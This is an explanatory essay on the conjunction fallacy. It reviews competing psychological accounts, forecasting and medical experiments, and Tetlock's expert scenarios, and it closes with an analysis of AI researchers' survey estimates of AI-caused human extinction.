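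Problems that meet the conditions but produce few errors count more directly against the account. Tentori and Crupi replied with new data and argued that Schupbach's results, properly interpreted, do not undermine their view. The theorem is compatible with some problems of this kind, because it shows which claim the evidence supports more but not how much more. If a description had no bearing on the plain claim and raised the probability of the added conjunct from 50% to 51%, it would meet the conditions, but few people would notice the difference. With this defence, however, the account must also predict that errors should become more common as people perceive more support.

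Another exception involves a different error. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) summarises work by Jönsson and Assarsson (2016) on people who think "All sofas have backrests" is more likely than "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". The first statement implies the second, so it cannot be more likely. The problem supplies no evidence, so both statements score zero for confirmation. Jönsson and Assarsson tried several repairs, such as treating people's background knowledge as the evidence or letting the statements support each other, and found that none worked. Their argument limits what the confirmation account can explain, but it refutes the account of ordinary conjunctions only if the two errors have the same cause.

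### A quantum model that fits the same results

In 2011, the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and others proposed that people combine probabilities by the mathematical rules of quantum theory. Their model does not assume that quantum physics affects thinking. Tentori and Crupi argued that the 2013 experiments, in which errors favoured well-supported details over probable ones, contradict the model. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues replied in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* (2015) with a version of the model that reproduces those results.

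In a simplified version, an arrow represents a person's beliefs about Linda, and each answer to a question has its own direction. The probability of an answer is the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction, so the closer the two are, the more probable the answer is. When the person accepts an answer, the arrow turns to that answer's direction, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from there.

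Suppose the arrow starts 75 degrees from "bank teller", and "feminist" lies between the two, 25 degrees from the arrow and 50 from "bank teller". Someone who considers only whether Linda is a bank teller gets a probability of 7%. Someone who considers feminism first gets 82% for "feminist", and the arrow moves there. It is now 50 degrees from "bank teller", which gives 41%. The product is 34%, so the conjunction looks five times as probable as "bank teller" alone. In the opposite order, the product is 7% times 41%, or about 3%, and there is no fallacy. Polarised light follows the same rule, so adding a slanted filter between two nearly crossed ones can let more light through.

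Order matters in this way only if a person takes the questions one at a time. Busemeyer and colleagues call such questions incompatible, and suggest that people lack the experience or the mental capacity to picture every combination of the answers at once. Where people can picture the combinations, the questions are compatible and the conjunction rule holds. Busemeyer and colleagues treat feminism and bank telling as incompatible but black shoes and bank telling as compatible, because everyone has met plenty of working women in black shoes. They also assume that people start with the likelier of the two claims. With suitable starting arrows and angles, the model gives these probabilities:

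| Plain claim | Alone | With a supported detail | With a very common detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | 7% | Feminist: 29% | Owns black shoes: 6% |
| A violin graduate is a mountain climber | 5% | Gives music lessons: 6% | Owns an umbrella: 4% |
| A person is American | 1.1% | Overweight: 15% | Owns an umbrella: 1.0% |

Supported details produce the fallacy in all three rows, and common details do not. However, Busemeyer and colleagues chose the angles and decided which questions to treat as incompatible after they knew the results. They concede that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Their calculations show that the 2013 experiments do not refute quantum models, but give little reason to believe one.

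Busemeyer and colleagues propose two tests to separate the theories. In one, some people judge the conjunction first and others judge the plain claim first. The quantum model implies more errors when the conjunction comes first, because people who have just considered "bank teller" will tend to start from there when they judge the conjunction. On Busemeyer and colleagues' reading, the confirmation account clearly predicts errors when the plain claim comes first and makes no firm prediction for the other order. They report that Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003) had already run this test in *The Conjunction Effect*, and that the fallacy appeared only when the conjunction came first. That favours the quantum model, but a more ordinary explanation is that people who have just given "bank teller" a low number have that number in front of them when they judge the conjunction.

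The other test displays the combinations in a table or as nested groups. This should make the questions compatible, and several experiments have found that it sharply reduces errors. But a table also lets people see that one group contains the other, so they no longer need a shortcut. We would therefore expect the same improvement if their usual shortcut were confirmation.

The evidence for the quantum approach is stronger outside the conjunction fallacy. The approach implies that the share of people who answer yes to one of two questions and no to the other stays the same when the question order is reversed, even if the answers to each question shift. Busemeyer and colleagues report that this held across 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 respondents each. These results support the model's treatment of question order, but they don't establish whether order is what misleads people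 about Linda.

In the model, people start with the likelier part and multiply its probability by a second probability, so the result can never exceed the probability of the likelier part. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that people sometimes rate a conjunction above both its parts, as 49% of the internists did with thalassaemia trait and alcoholism. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) reports tests of models of this family by other researchers.

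### Do people who see more support make more errors?

Fisk and colleagues tested whether errors increase with perceived support by giving five problems to 80 students and staff at a university in north-west England. For each problem, participants rated the probability of two claims and of their conjunction from 0 to 100. They then judged how far one piece of information strengthened or weakened a claim. The three problems about Ollie, Linda and Bill came with a description. The other two, about Tom and Rick, did not, so any support for one claim had to come from the other.

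| Person | Claims in the conjunction | Description given? | Fallacy rate | Mean support for the added conjunct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie | Mountaineer, gives music lessons | Yes | 44% | 17.6 |
| Linda | Bank teller, feminist | Yes | 36% | 15.8 |
| Bill | Plays jazz, accountant | Yes | 41% | 16.1 |
| Tom | Over 55, has had a heart attack | No | 33% | 15.6 |
| Rick | Competes in athletics, under 25 | No | 33% | 13.7 |

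Tentori, Crupi and Russo proposed in 2013 that, where there is a description, errors are more common the more the description supports the added conjunct, the more the plain claim supports the added conjunct, and the less the description supports the plain claim. For Ollie, Linda and Bill, only the last prediction held. The description's support for the added conjunct, which is central to the account, had no significant effect (p = 0.12 in an analysis that allowed for individual differences). In that analysis, support from the plain claim had a barely significant effect in the wrong direction.

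The results for Tom and Rick were mixed. In an analysis that treated everyone alike, the link between support and errors fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). An analysis that allowed for individual differences found that people made significantly more errors when they saw more support, as the account predicts (p = 0.03), though the strength of the link varied from person to person. Greater support did not go with a higher rating for the conjunction itself in either group of problems.

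That last finding seems to leave confirmation with no way to cause the fallacy, which Fisk and colleagues treat as a serious difficulty. But in the three problems with descriptions, people who saw more support for the added conjunct, such as Linda's feminism, tended to give lower ratings to the plain claim, such as "bank teller". A lower rating for the plain claim makes the fallacy easier to commit even if the rating for the conjunction does not change. Fisk and colleagues had thought this effect implausible and did not predict it, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

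Fisk and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to think confirmation plays a significant role, but their figures do not rule out a large one. For Ollie, Linda and Bill, the analysis that allowed for individual differences implies that an extra ten points of perceived support roughly doubled a person's odds of making the error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a fivefold rise. They argue from simulation studies that 80 participants were enough to detect an effect, but that depends on the effect's size, and an interval this wide is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

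Fisk and colleagues also tested a different question from the earlier experiments. Tentori and colleagues varied the detail itself, so that one option had much more support than the other. Fisk and colleagues used only well-supported details and compared people who rated that support higher with people who rated it lower. Their five averages all lie between 13.7 and 17.6, and much of the remaining variation may reflect how people use a rating scale, which would hide a real effect.

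A correlational test, however, has the advantage that everyone judges the same details, so the result cannot come from some other difference between music lessons and umbrellas.

### Support or relevance?

One such difference is that an umbrella seems an odd thing to mention about a violinist. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025) argue in *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?* that the 2013 experiments have this problem throughout, because the supported details were also conversationally relevant, meaning they fitted the topic or question under discussion, while the merely probable details were not.

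Chung and colleagues ran two experiments that altered the 2013 design so that an added conjunct became relevant while its probability and confirmation stayed the same. Making it relevant increased the rate of the fallacy. To take an invented example, if people are discussing whether O. would be a good companion on a rainy walk, it matters whether O. owns an umbrella, but the discussion doesn't make O. more likely to own one.

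These experiments are good evidence that relevance causes errors, and they weaken the 2013 evidence for confirmation. To test whether confirmation has an effect beyond relevance, researchers need to vary support while holding relevance fixed. One of the 2013 problems comes close. According to Busemeyer and colleagues' summary, it described a Russian woman and paired "lives in New York" with either "is an interpreter" or "is not an interpreter". Both details are about whether she is an interpreter, so they should be equally relevant, and people still favoured the supported one. But one option contains a "not", the same flaw as in Russo's problem about the obese American.

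Two of Chung's co-authors had already developed a theory in which relevance matters. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2022) ask where Latif will go to law school. Of earlier applicants with the same offers, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it is more likely to be true than "Yale". Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they guess, and they explain the conjunction fallacy in the same way. "Feminist bank teller" is less likely to be true than "bank teller", but it is more informative.

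A simple scoring rule can quantify the trade-off between probability and specificity. A guess's score is its probability, doubled for each possible answer it rules out. "Yale" rules out three schools and scores 0.38 × 8, or 3.0. "Yale or Harvard" scores 0.68 × 4, or 2.7, and "not Yale" scores 0.62 × 2, or 1.2. If the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 2, "Yale or Harvard" scores highest, but "not Yale" never does.

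Suppose listeners want to know both whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist. Of the four possible combinations, "bank teller" rules out two and "feminist bank teller" rules out three, so adding the detail doubles the informativeness score. It also multiplies the probability by the chance that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller. If that chance is 60%, the overall score rises by a factor of 1.2 and the conjunction is the better guess. In general, a relevant detail improves a guess when its probability, given the plain claim, is greater than one divided by the factor by which it multiplies the informativeness score.

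Under this rule, relevance decides whether a detail counts, and probability decides whether it helps. This makes two of the problems in Russo's thesis hard to explain. People gave the supported details average probabilities of only 16% and 19%, yet most participants still made the error, usually by choosing those details. The rule would need a multiplier of five or six to produce such answers, but any multiplier above 1.8 already makes "Yale" a better guess than "Yale or Harvard". The multiplier may vary between situations, and some estimates may have been much higher than the average, but confirmation still explains these errors more easily.

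If conversation is an important source of the fallacy, errors should be less common in tasks without a speaker or a story. *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a 2026 conference poster by Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger, reports experiments that used tightly controlled visual stimuli instead of written sketches. Errors were rare among the 41 participants, and representativeness had no significant effect. The low error rate fits the conversational view, but so few errors in a sample of 41 provide little evidence about what affects them. Ludwin-Peery's experiments on physical scenes did produce the fallacy, so replacing personality sketches does not reliably remove it.

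### Can noise do the work?

Costello and Watts later developed a version of Costello's random-error theory in which the errors come from memory. In this version, people estimate how common something is by counting cases they remember, and they misread each case with some small probability. They misread conjunctions slightly more often because conjunctions are more complicated to check.

Suppose someone remembers 1,000 women like Linda, of whom 20 are bank tellers and 12 are feminist bank tellers, and misreads one case in ten when looking for bank tellers. On average, the person correctly counts 18 of the 20 but also counts 98 of the other 980 by mistake, which gives an estimate of 116 in 1,000, or 11.6%. If the person misreads 15% of cases when looking for feminist bank tellers, they correctly count about 10 of the 12 and mistakenly count about 148 of the other 988, which gives an estimate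 of 15.8%. The conjunction then seems more probable than "bank teller" alone, although the person has not used a faulty rule.

The model also makes a prediction unrelated to the fallacy. For any two claims, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Noise shifts both sides of this equation up or down and largely cancels out, so people's estimates should come close to satisfying it even when each estimate is biased, and Costello and Watts found that they do.

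In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) accept several of Costello and Watts's points but object to the word "rational", because judgments are still systematically biased if noise regularly pushes estimates in the same direction. They also argue that the 2013 experiments contradict the model, which implies that errors about the violinist should favour the umbrella.

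Costello and Watts replied the same year. According to Fisk and colleagues, they argued that their noise model can produce the 2013 pattern under certain circumstances and that it predicts the overall frequency of the fallacy better than the confirmation account does. Both sides may be right, since noise can determine how often people make errors while support determines which detail they prefer when they do. But the noise model needs an extra assumption to explain why people choose the more probable detail less often, and the confirmation account doesn't.

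### Explanations and patterns

People might also prefer whichever claim best explains what they know. One definition of a claim's explanatory power is how strongly it would lead someone to expect the evidence. In the population of 100,000 women used earlier, the sketch of Linda fits 10 of the 2,000 bank tellers (0.5%) and 6 of the 100 feminist bank tellers (6%), so on this definition the conjunction explains the sketch twelve times as well.

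The explanatory power theory is hard to tell apart from the confirmation account. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio measure of confirmation equals the probability of the evidence given the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The overall probability is the same for every claim being compared, so explanatory power and the ratio measure rank the claims in the same order.

Explanation and confirmation differ if "explain" has its everyday meaning of giving a cause. Being over 55 helps to explain a heart attack, but giving music lessons does not explain a violin degree, which normally comes first, and being able to ski does not explain being Swiss. People favoured both the music lessons and the skiing, so a search for causes cannot fully account for the effect, although it may strengthen it in problems about illness or accidents.

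Momme von Sydow (2016) proposed that people ask which logical pattern best describes a set of cases. If nearly everyone in a room is both tall and left-handed, "tall and left-handed" describes the room better than "tall" does, even though "tall" is true of at least as many people. Von Sydow showed participants various distributions of cases, and their choices fitted this theory better than its rivals, including the confirmation account. But Fisk and colleagues point out that these distributions did not resemble the classic problems. Their own participants thought there was a 67% chance that Bill was an accountant and a 30% chance that he played jazz. If the two are independent, the most common combination is an accountant who does not play jazz. The pattern theory then predicts no fallacy for Bill, but 41% of the participants committed it.

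### What happens when a story gains a detail?

The theories disagree about which details should make a story seem more probable. Take the forecast that a large bank will fail next year, and suppose that its probability is 2%. The newspapers report that office buildings are losing value. A forecaster could add any of three details:

- The bank fails **after losses on office loans**. The news supports this, but there are many other ways for a bank to fail, so its probability given a failure is only 30%.
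- The bank fails **while the finance minister stays in office**. This is 90% likely given a failure, and interests people who follow politics, but neither the news nor the failure makes it more likely.
- The bank fails and **its head office has a lift**. This is almost certain, and nobody cares.

| Theory | Losses on office loans | Minister stays | Head office has a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Seems more probable | No gain | No gain |
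| Causal explanation | Seems more probable | No gain | No gain |
| Good guesses | Gains only if readers value informativeness highly | Gains if readers care about the minister | No gain |
| Averaging | Gains | Gains more | Gains most |
| Random noise | Can gain | Can gain slightly more | Can gain slightly more again |
| Quantum model | Gains if readers consider the loans first and separately | No gain if readers can picture both together | No gain if readers can picture both together |

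The most informative comparison is between the office loans and the minister. Both details could interest a reader, so relevance alone would not explain a preference for either, and the loans are less probable but better supported. If readers find the version with the loans more convincing, confirmation or causal explanation is probably influencing them. If they prefer the version with the minister, probability matters more to them than support.

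The quantum model also predicts that readers should make fewer errors if they judge the chance of a bank failure before they see the longer story. *The Conjunction Effect* reports a result relevant to stories with several details. People committed the fallacy with conjunctions of three statements as well as two, but they rated the three-part conjunctions as less likely, so they were allowing for the extra statement, though not enough.

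## Does a forecast seem more probable when it is told as a story?

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Its average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Its average was 0.47%.

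The longer forecast adds an invasion, so it cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this removes a complication of the Linda problem, because nobody could have taken the short forecast to mean "a break in relations without an invasion".

The forecasters gave similar answers about oil. Three months earlier, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had given similar answers about a flood. Again, separate groups judged the two versions.

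| Plain outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Plain outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |

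All three differences were statistically significant, but "three times as likely" makes them sound larger than they are. The averages are geometric means of answers on a nine-point scale, with options at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and so on. The gap for Poland is roughly one step on that scale, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the gaps for oil and the flood are about a third of a step.

### Why a cause makes the outcome seem likelier

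Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely the two are together. Someone who reads about an invasion of Poland thinks about how Washington would react, and breaking off relations seems fairly likely. People then use that probability as an anchor, a starting figure from which they adjust too little.

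Suppose there is a 1% chance of an invasion, and a 30% chance that relations break down if it happens. The chance of the full story, an invasion and a breakdown, is 0.3%. If there is also a 0.2% chance that relations break down for some other reason, the total chance of a breakdown is 0.5%. A reader who starts at 30% and adjusts most of the way down, to 1%, still gives the story twice the probability of a breakdown from any cause.

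People might instead have misread the question as "how likely is a break in relations if there is an invasion?" Tversky and Kahneman checked for this with a survey question about heart attacks. Students who broke the conjunction rule estimated, on average, that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group of 55 students was asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had one, and their average answer was 59%. If the first group had been answering the second group's question, the two averages should have been about the same.

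The confirmation account explains the forecasts in much the same way. In the invented example, an invasion raises the probability of a break in relations from 0.5% to 30%, and a break would raise the probability of an invasion from 1% to 60%, so each strongly confirms the other. Anchoring can make a story seem more probable than its outcome alone only if the cause confirms the outcome. The same causes can therefore produce the error under both explanations, and these experiments can't distinguish between them.

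Tversky and Kahneman also considered whether people prefer detailed forecasts because they are more informative, an explanation Dorst and Mandelkern later proposed for guesses in general. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this preference could make the error harder to avoid, but doubted that it was the main cause, since people also make the error when they give numerical estimates or choose bets. Chung and colleagues' experiments on relevance make this explanation harder to dismiss. A plausible cause is nearly always relevant to a forecast, so the Poland experiment can't separate the effect of relevance from that of support either.

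A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Tversky and Kahneman described John P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and asked 171 students to rank what a police investigation might find. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. Without the motive, 23% of students ranked the killing as more likely than John P. being a drug addict. With it, 50% did. The average rank of the killing differed much less between the two groups, at 3.17 without the motive and 2.90 with it, where 1 was the most probable.

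From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause or motive tends to raise estimates when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind without a prompt. They suggested that the oil effect was smaller than the Poland effect because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of prices. But the flood effect was proportionally even smaller, even though people are unlikely to think first of a Californian earthquake when they read "flood". These three forecasts alone are therefore weak evidence that the obviousness of a cause matters.

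### When a forecast lists several routes

Thinking in stories can also make people underestimate how probable an outcome is. A plan usually succeeds through one chain of likely steps but can fail in many ways, each unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes success seem more likely than failure, even when the two are equally probable. Listing the ways to fail may correct this, but lists also raise estimates, sometimes by too much.

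A story that names one of several possible causes should lower a forecast's probability, but a list of all the possible causes should leave it unchanged. Suppose a ferry service could stop next winter because of storm damage (3%), a strike (2%), bankruptcy (1%) or something else (2%), and that only one of these can happen. The probability that the service stops is 8%. A story in which the crew strikes and the service stops has a probability of only 2%, because it requires a particular cause. "The service stops because of storm damage, a strike, bankruptcy or something else" is a longer description of the same outcome, so its probability is still 8%.

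Breaking an outcome into particular routes like this is called unpacking. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If H is the claim in question and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

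*s*(H) / [*s*(H) + *s*(A)].

This kind of support measures how strong a case seems overall, so it is not the same as confirmation.

The theory assumes that unpacking a description usually increases its support. Suppose "the government falls this year" has a support of 2 and "the government survives" has a support of 8. The judged probability of a fall is 2/10, or 20%. We can unpack the first description into "the government falls because it loses a budget vote, because a coalition partner leaves, or for some other reason". If the three parts have supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, the total is 4, and the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33%. If we unpack the government's survival instead and its support rises from 8 to 14, the judged probability of a fall drops to 2/16, or about 13%.

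In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the woman had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

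On the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. On the long list, they gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The long list may have improved these judgments, because a doctor who forgets appendicitis will give too much weight to everything else.

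Another experiment left much less room for forgetting. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
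| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The four outcomes cover every possibility and do not overlap, so their probabilities should total 100%. Physicians already know that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute this result to people giving more weight to the possibility they are asked about than to the ones the question leaves out. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that its outcome was likely. In non-medical experiments, people's estimates totaled more than 100% even when they knew that chance had picked the question, for example when the last digit of a person's phone number determined which family size they had to judge.

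Support theory predicts that the excess will disappear when there are only two possibilities and people compare them directly. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 medical students how likely the man was to survive his hospital stay, and the other half how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people overrate a specific possibility when its alternatives are left vague, rather than overrating every outcome they are asked about.

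However, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that judgments of two complementary possibilities sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. They proposed extending support theory to account for both. These results count against the formula above, which implies a total of exactly 100%, but they give no reason to think that anything the physicians could have learned would explain their total of 164%.

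Unpacking can change decisions as well. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had taken steroids for years. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

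Tversky and Koehler found that the total of people's probability estimates rises further when the evidence fits several possibilities at once. If only four people had the key to a safe, all four are tall, and a guard saw a tall thief, the sighting fits all four equally well. A suspect who began at 25% should therefore stay there. But people who consider the suspects one at a time may think the sighting makes each of them more likely to be guilty.

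### Experts imagine the future

Many organisations use scenarios to make their planners less overconfident. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the practice on expert forecasters and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One exercise concerned the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, and another concerned the Japanese economy.

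In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that the experts' probabilities for the basic Canadian question added up to 100%. Tetlock then divided the possible futures into branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility between the two sides. After the experts judged these branches, their probabilities added up to 158% on average.

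Each branch was a short story, and together the branches formed a list, so the exercise combined both effects. Tetlock's explanation resembles the attention effect in the medical study. He writes that as the experts follow one vivid route after another, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus" (quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, 2006).

Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas and revise their views readily "foxes", and those who fit events into one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they did worst here. Their probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 209% instead of 100%. More detail made this overestimation worse. In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more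 for specialists than for other forecasters, and more when the scenario involved change than when things stayed as they were.

When experts' probabilities add up to more than 100%, scaling them back to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. After the exercise, the routes to a break-up add up to 80% and the routes to staying together add up to 100%. Dividing both by 1.8 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 44%, more than double the original 20%.

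LeCompte writes that when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise. Collins reports that this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs. LeCompte rightly describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Many experts judged the same few questions, so an unusual outcome in one country could make a whole group look inaccurate. The totals above 100% are stronger evidence, because they would be wrong whatever happened to Canada.

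Tetlock's experts often remembered their earlier forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and LeCompte reports that scenarios based on the actual conditions at the time partly corrected their memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and foxes were again the most affected.

Hedgehogs may have resisted these stories for poor reasons. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken a different course. An expert who dismisses every story that conflicts with a theory won't be misled by those stories, but won't learn from them either.

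### Has the reader made an error or learned something?

A higher estimate after reading a story is sometimes reasonable. Suppose we ask one group how likely it is that 8,051 has a whole-number divisor other than 1 and itself. Few people can tell at a glance, and the average answer might be 60%. We ask another group how likely it is that 8,051 has such a divisor and that 83 is one. They can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so their answer should be almost 100%. The second claim is more specific, but it also gives people a way to check it, so neither group has made an error.

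The forecast about Poland may have worked in the same way. Someone asked only about diplomatic relations might think of a spy scandal or a trade dispute and give a tiny probability, while a reader of the longer version learns, or remembers, that an invasion is the most serious threat to relations. Tversky and Kahneman's remark that a cause has more effect when it is not obvious supports this interpretation, because readers would already have thought of an obvious cause.

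Learning has a limit, however. If a story reveals a new route to an outcome, it should raise a reader's estimate of the plain outcome at least as high as the estimate for the story. It can never justify rating the story above the outcome once the reader has thought about both. This makes it possible to separate learning from error:

| Who judges what | If people only learn | If people make an error |
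|---|---|---|
| One group judges the plain outcome and another judges the story | The story can receive the higher estimate | The story can receive the higher estimate |
| A group reads the story but judges only the plain outcome | Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the story | Its estimate can be lower than the estimate for the story |
| The same people judge the story and the plain outcome | Nobody rates the story higher | Some people rate the story higher |
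| People judge every possible outcome | The estimates add up to 100% | The estimates can add up to more than 100% |

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments used only the first design, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Adding the second would help. If people read about the invasion and then put the probability of a break in relations at only 0.2%, the 0.47% given to the story would be hard to defend. A high answer would be harder to interpret, since the story might have taught people something or merely held their attention.

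When the same people judge both claims, they have every detail in front of them, so new information can't explain a higher rating for the longer one. The tennis forecasts about Björn Borg were tested this way, and most people still made the error. Tversky and Kahneman found it again with 96 Stanford students who read about Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. The students ranked several possible results of his next race by probability. One was that he would run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under 4 minutes. Seventy-six percent of the students ranked this combination above at least one of its two parts, and 48% ranked it above both.

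This design has weaknesses of its own. People who see both versions may adopt the exclusive reading that the Poland experiment avoided. Seeing both can also help them notice that one claim contains the other, whereas readers of a real forecast usually see only one version. Tversky and Kahneman therefore thought that comparing separate groups might give a more realistic picture of everyday judgment. For Linda, the choice of design made almost no difference. Undergraduates gave the conjunction an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4, whether the same students ranked both or separate groups ranked one each.

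The totals above 100% from Tetlock's experts and the Tel Aviv physicians also suggest error, since new information can shift probability between outcomes but can't raise the total past 100%. The doctors in the first medical experiment more plausibly learned something, because the extra diagnoses may have reminded them of a possibility they had overlooked. The same kind of list can therefore make some forecasts more accurate while inflating others.

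The detailed version of the Poland question probably reminded forecasters of a possible Soviet invasion rather than introducing the idea. The country had been in crisis since 1980 and under martial law since December 1981, so professional forecasters would already have known that an invasion was possible. But they may not have thought of it when the question mentioned only diplomatic relations. If so, the first group's 0.14% was too low. If the vivid link between invasion and reprisal swayed the second group too much, its 0.47% was too high. A reader's comment under *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that someone who has seen only one version, even knowing all about the bias, can't tell how far to adjust the estimate or whether the plainer version would have produced a better one.

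## Do people give higher odds to more specific AI catastrophes?

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters each judged the probability of either a plain outcome or the same outcome with a cause attached. AI researchers have since answered similarly structured questions about human extinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. All of them had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year.

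Each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in what came with it:

- The **broad** question asked about future AI advances causing this outcome.
- The **control** question asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
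- The **deadline** question asked about future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years.

A smaller survey in 2022 had used the first two.

| Question | Year | People | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Broad | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 |
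| Deadline | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

The control and deadline claims are both narrower than the broad one. If people lose control of AI systems and die out as a result, AI advances have caused their extinction, but AI advances could also cause it in other ways, for example if a terrorist group used AI to design a virus. The broad claim also has no deadline, so it includes any catastrophe within 100 years. A consistent person therefore gives the broad claim at least as high a probability as either of the others. Because the questions were assigned at random, the broad question should also have had the highest average answer, apart from sampling error. In both years, the control question had a higher average than the broad question.

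### Is the gap larger than chance?

The medians exaggerate the difference. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of the broad group and 51% of the control group answered 10% or more. The median is the middle answer, so it reaches 10% when half the group answers 10% or higher. If slightly fewer do, it drops to 5%, the next popular round number. A difference of four percentage points was therefore enough to double the median, and chance alone could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

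The means are more informative. The standard error of a mean, which measures how much the mean would vary from sample to sample, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the 2023 broad question that is 23 / √1,321, or 0.63 points, and for the control question it is 26 / √661, or 1.01 points. The gap between the means is 3.2 points, and its standard error is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or 1.19 points, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors.

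| Comparison | Gap in means | Standard error | How often chance would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control above broad, 2023 | 3.2 points | 1.2 | 7 times in 1,000 |
| Control above broad, 2022 | 4.8 points | 2.7 | 8 times in 100 |
| Deadline below broad, 2023 | 1.8 points | 1.1 | 9 times in 100 |

So respondents probably did give higher answers to the control question. The 2022 gap is in the same direction, though it would not be convincing alone. Respondents gave slightly lower answers to the deadline question, as they should, but that difference could be due to chance.

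The effect is still small compared with the disagreement among researchers, and it seems to come mostly from the higher answers. The middle half of responses spanned 29 points for the control question and 19 for the broad question.

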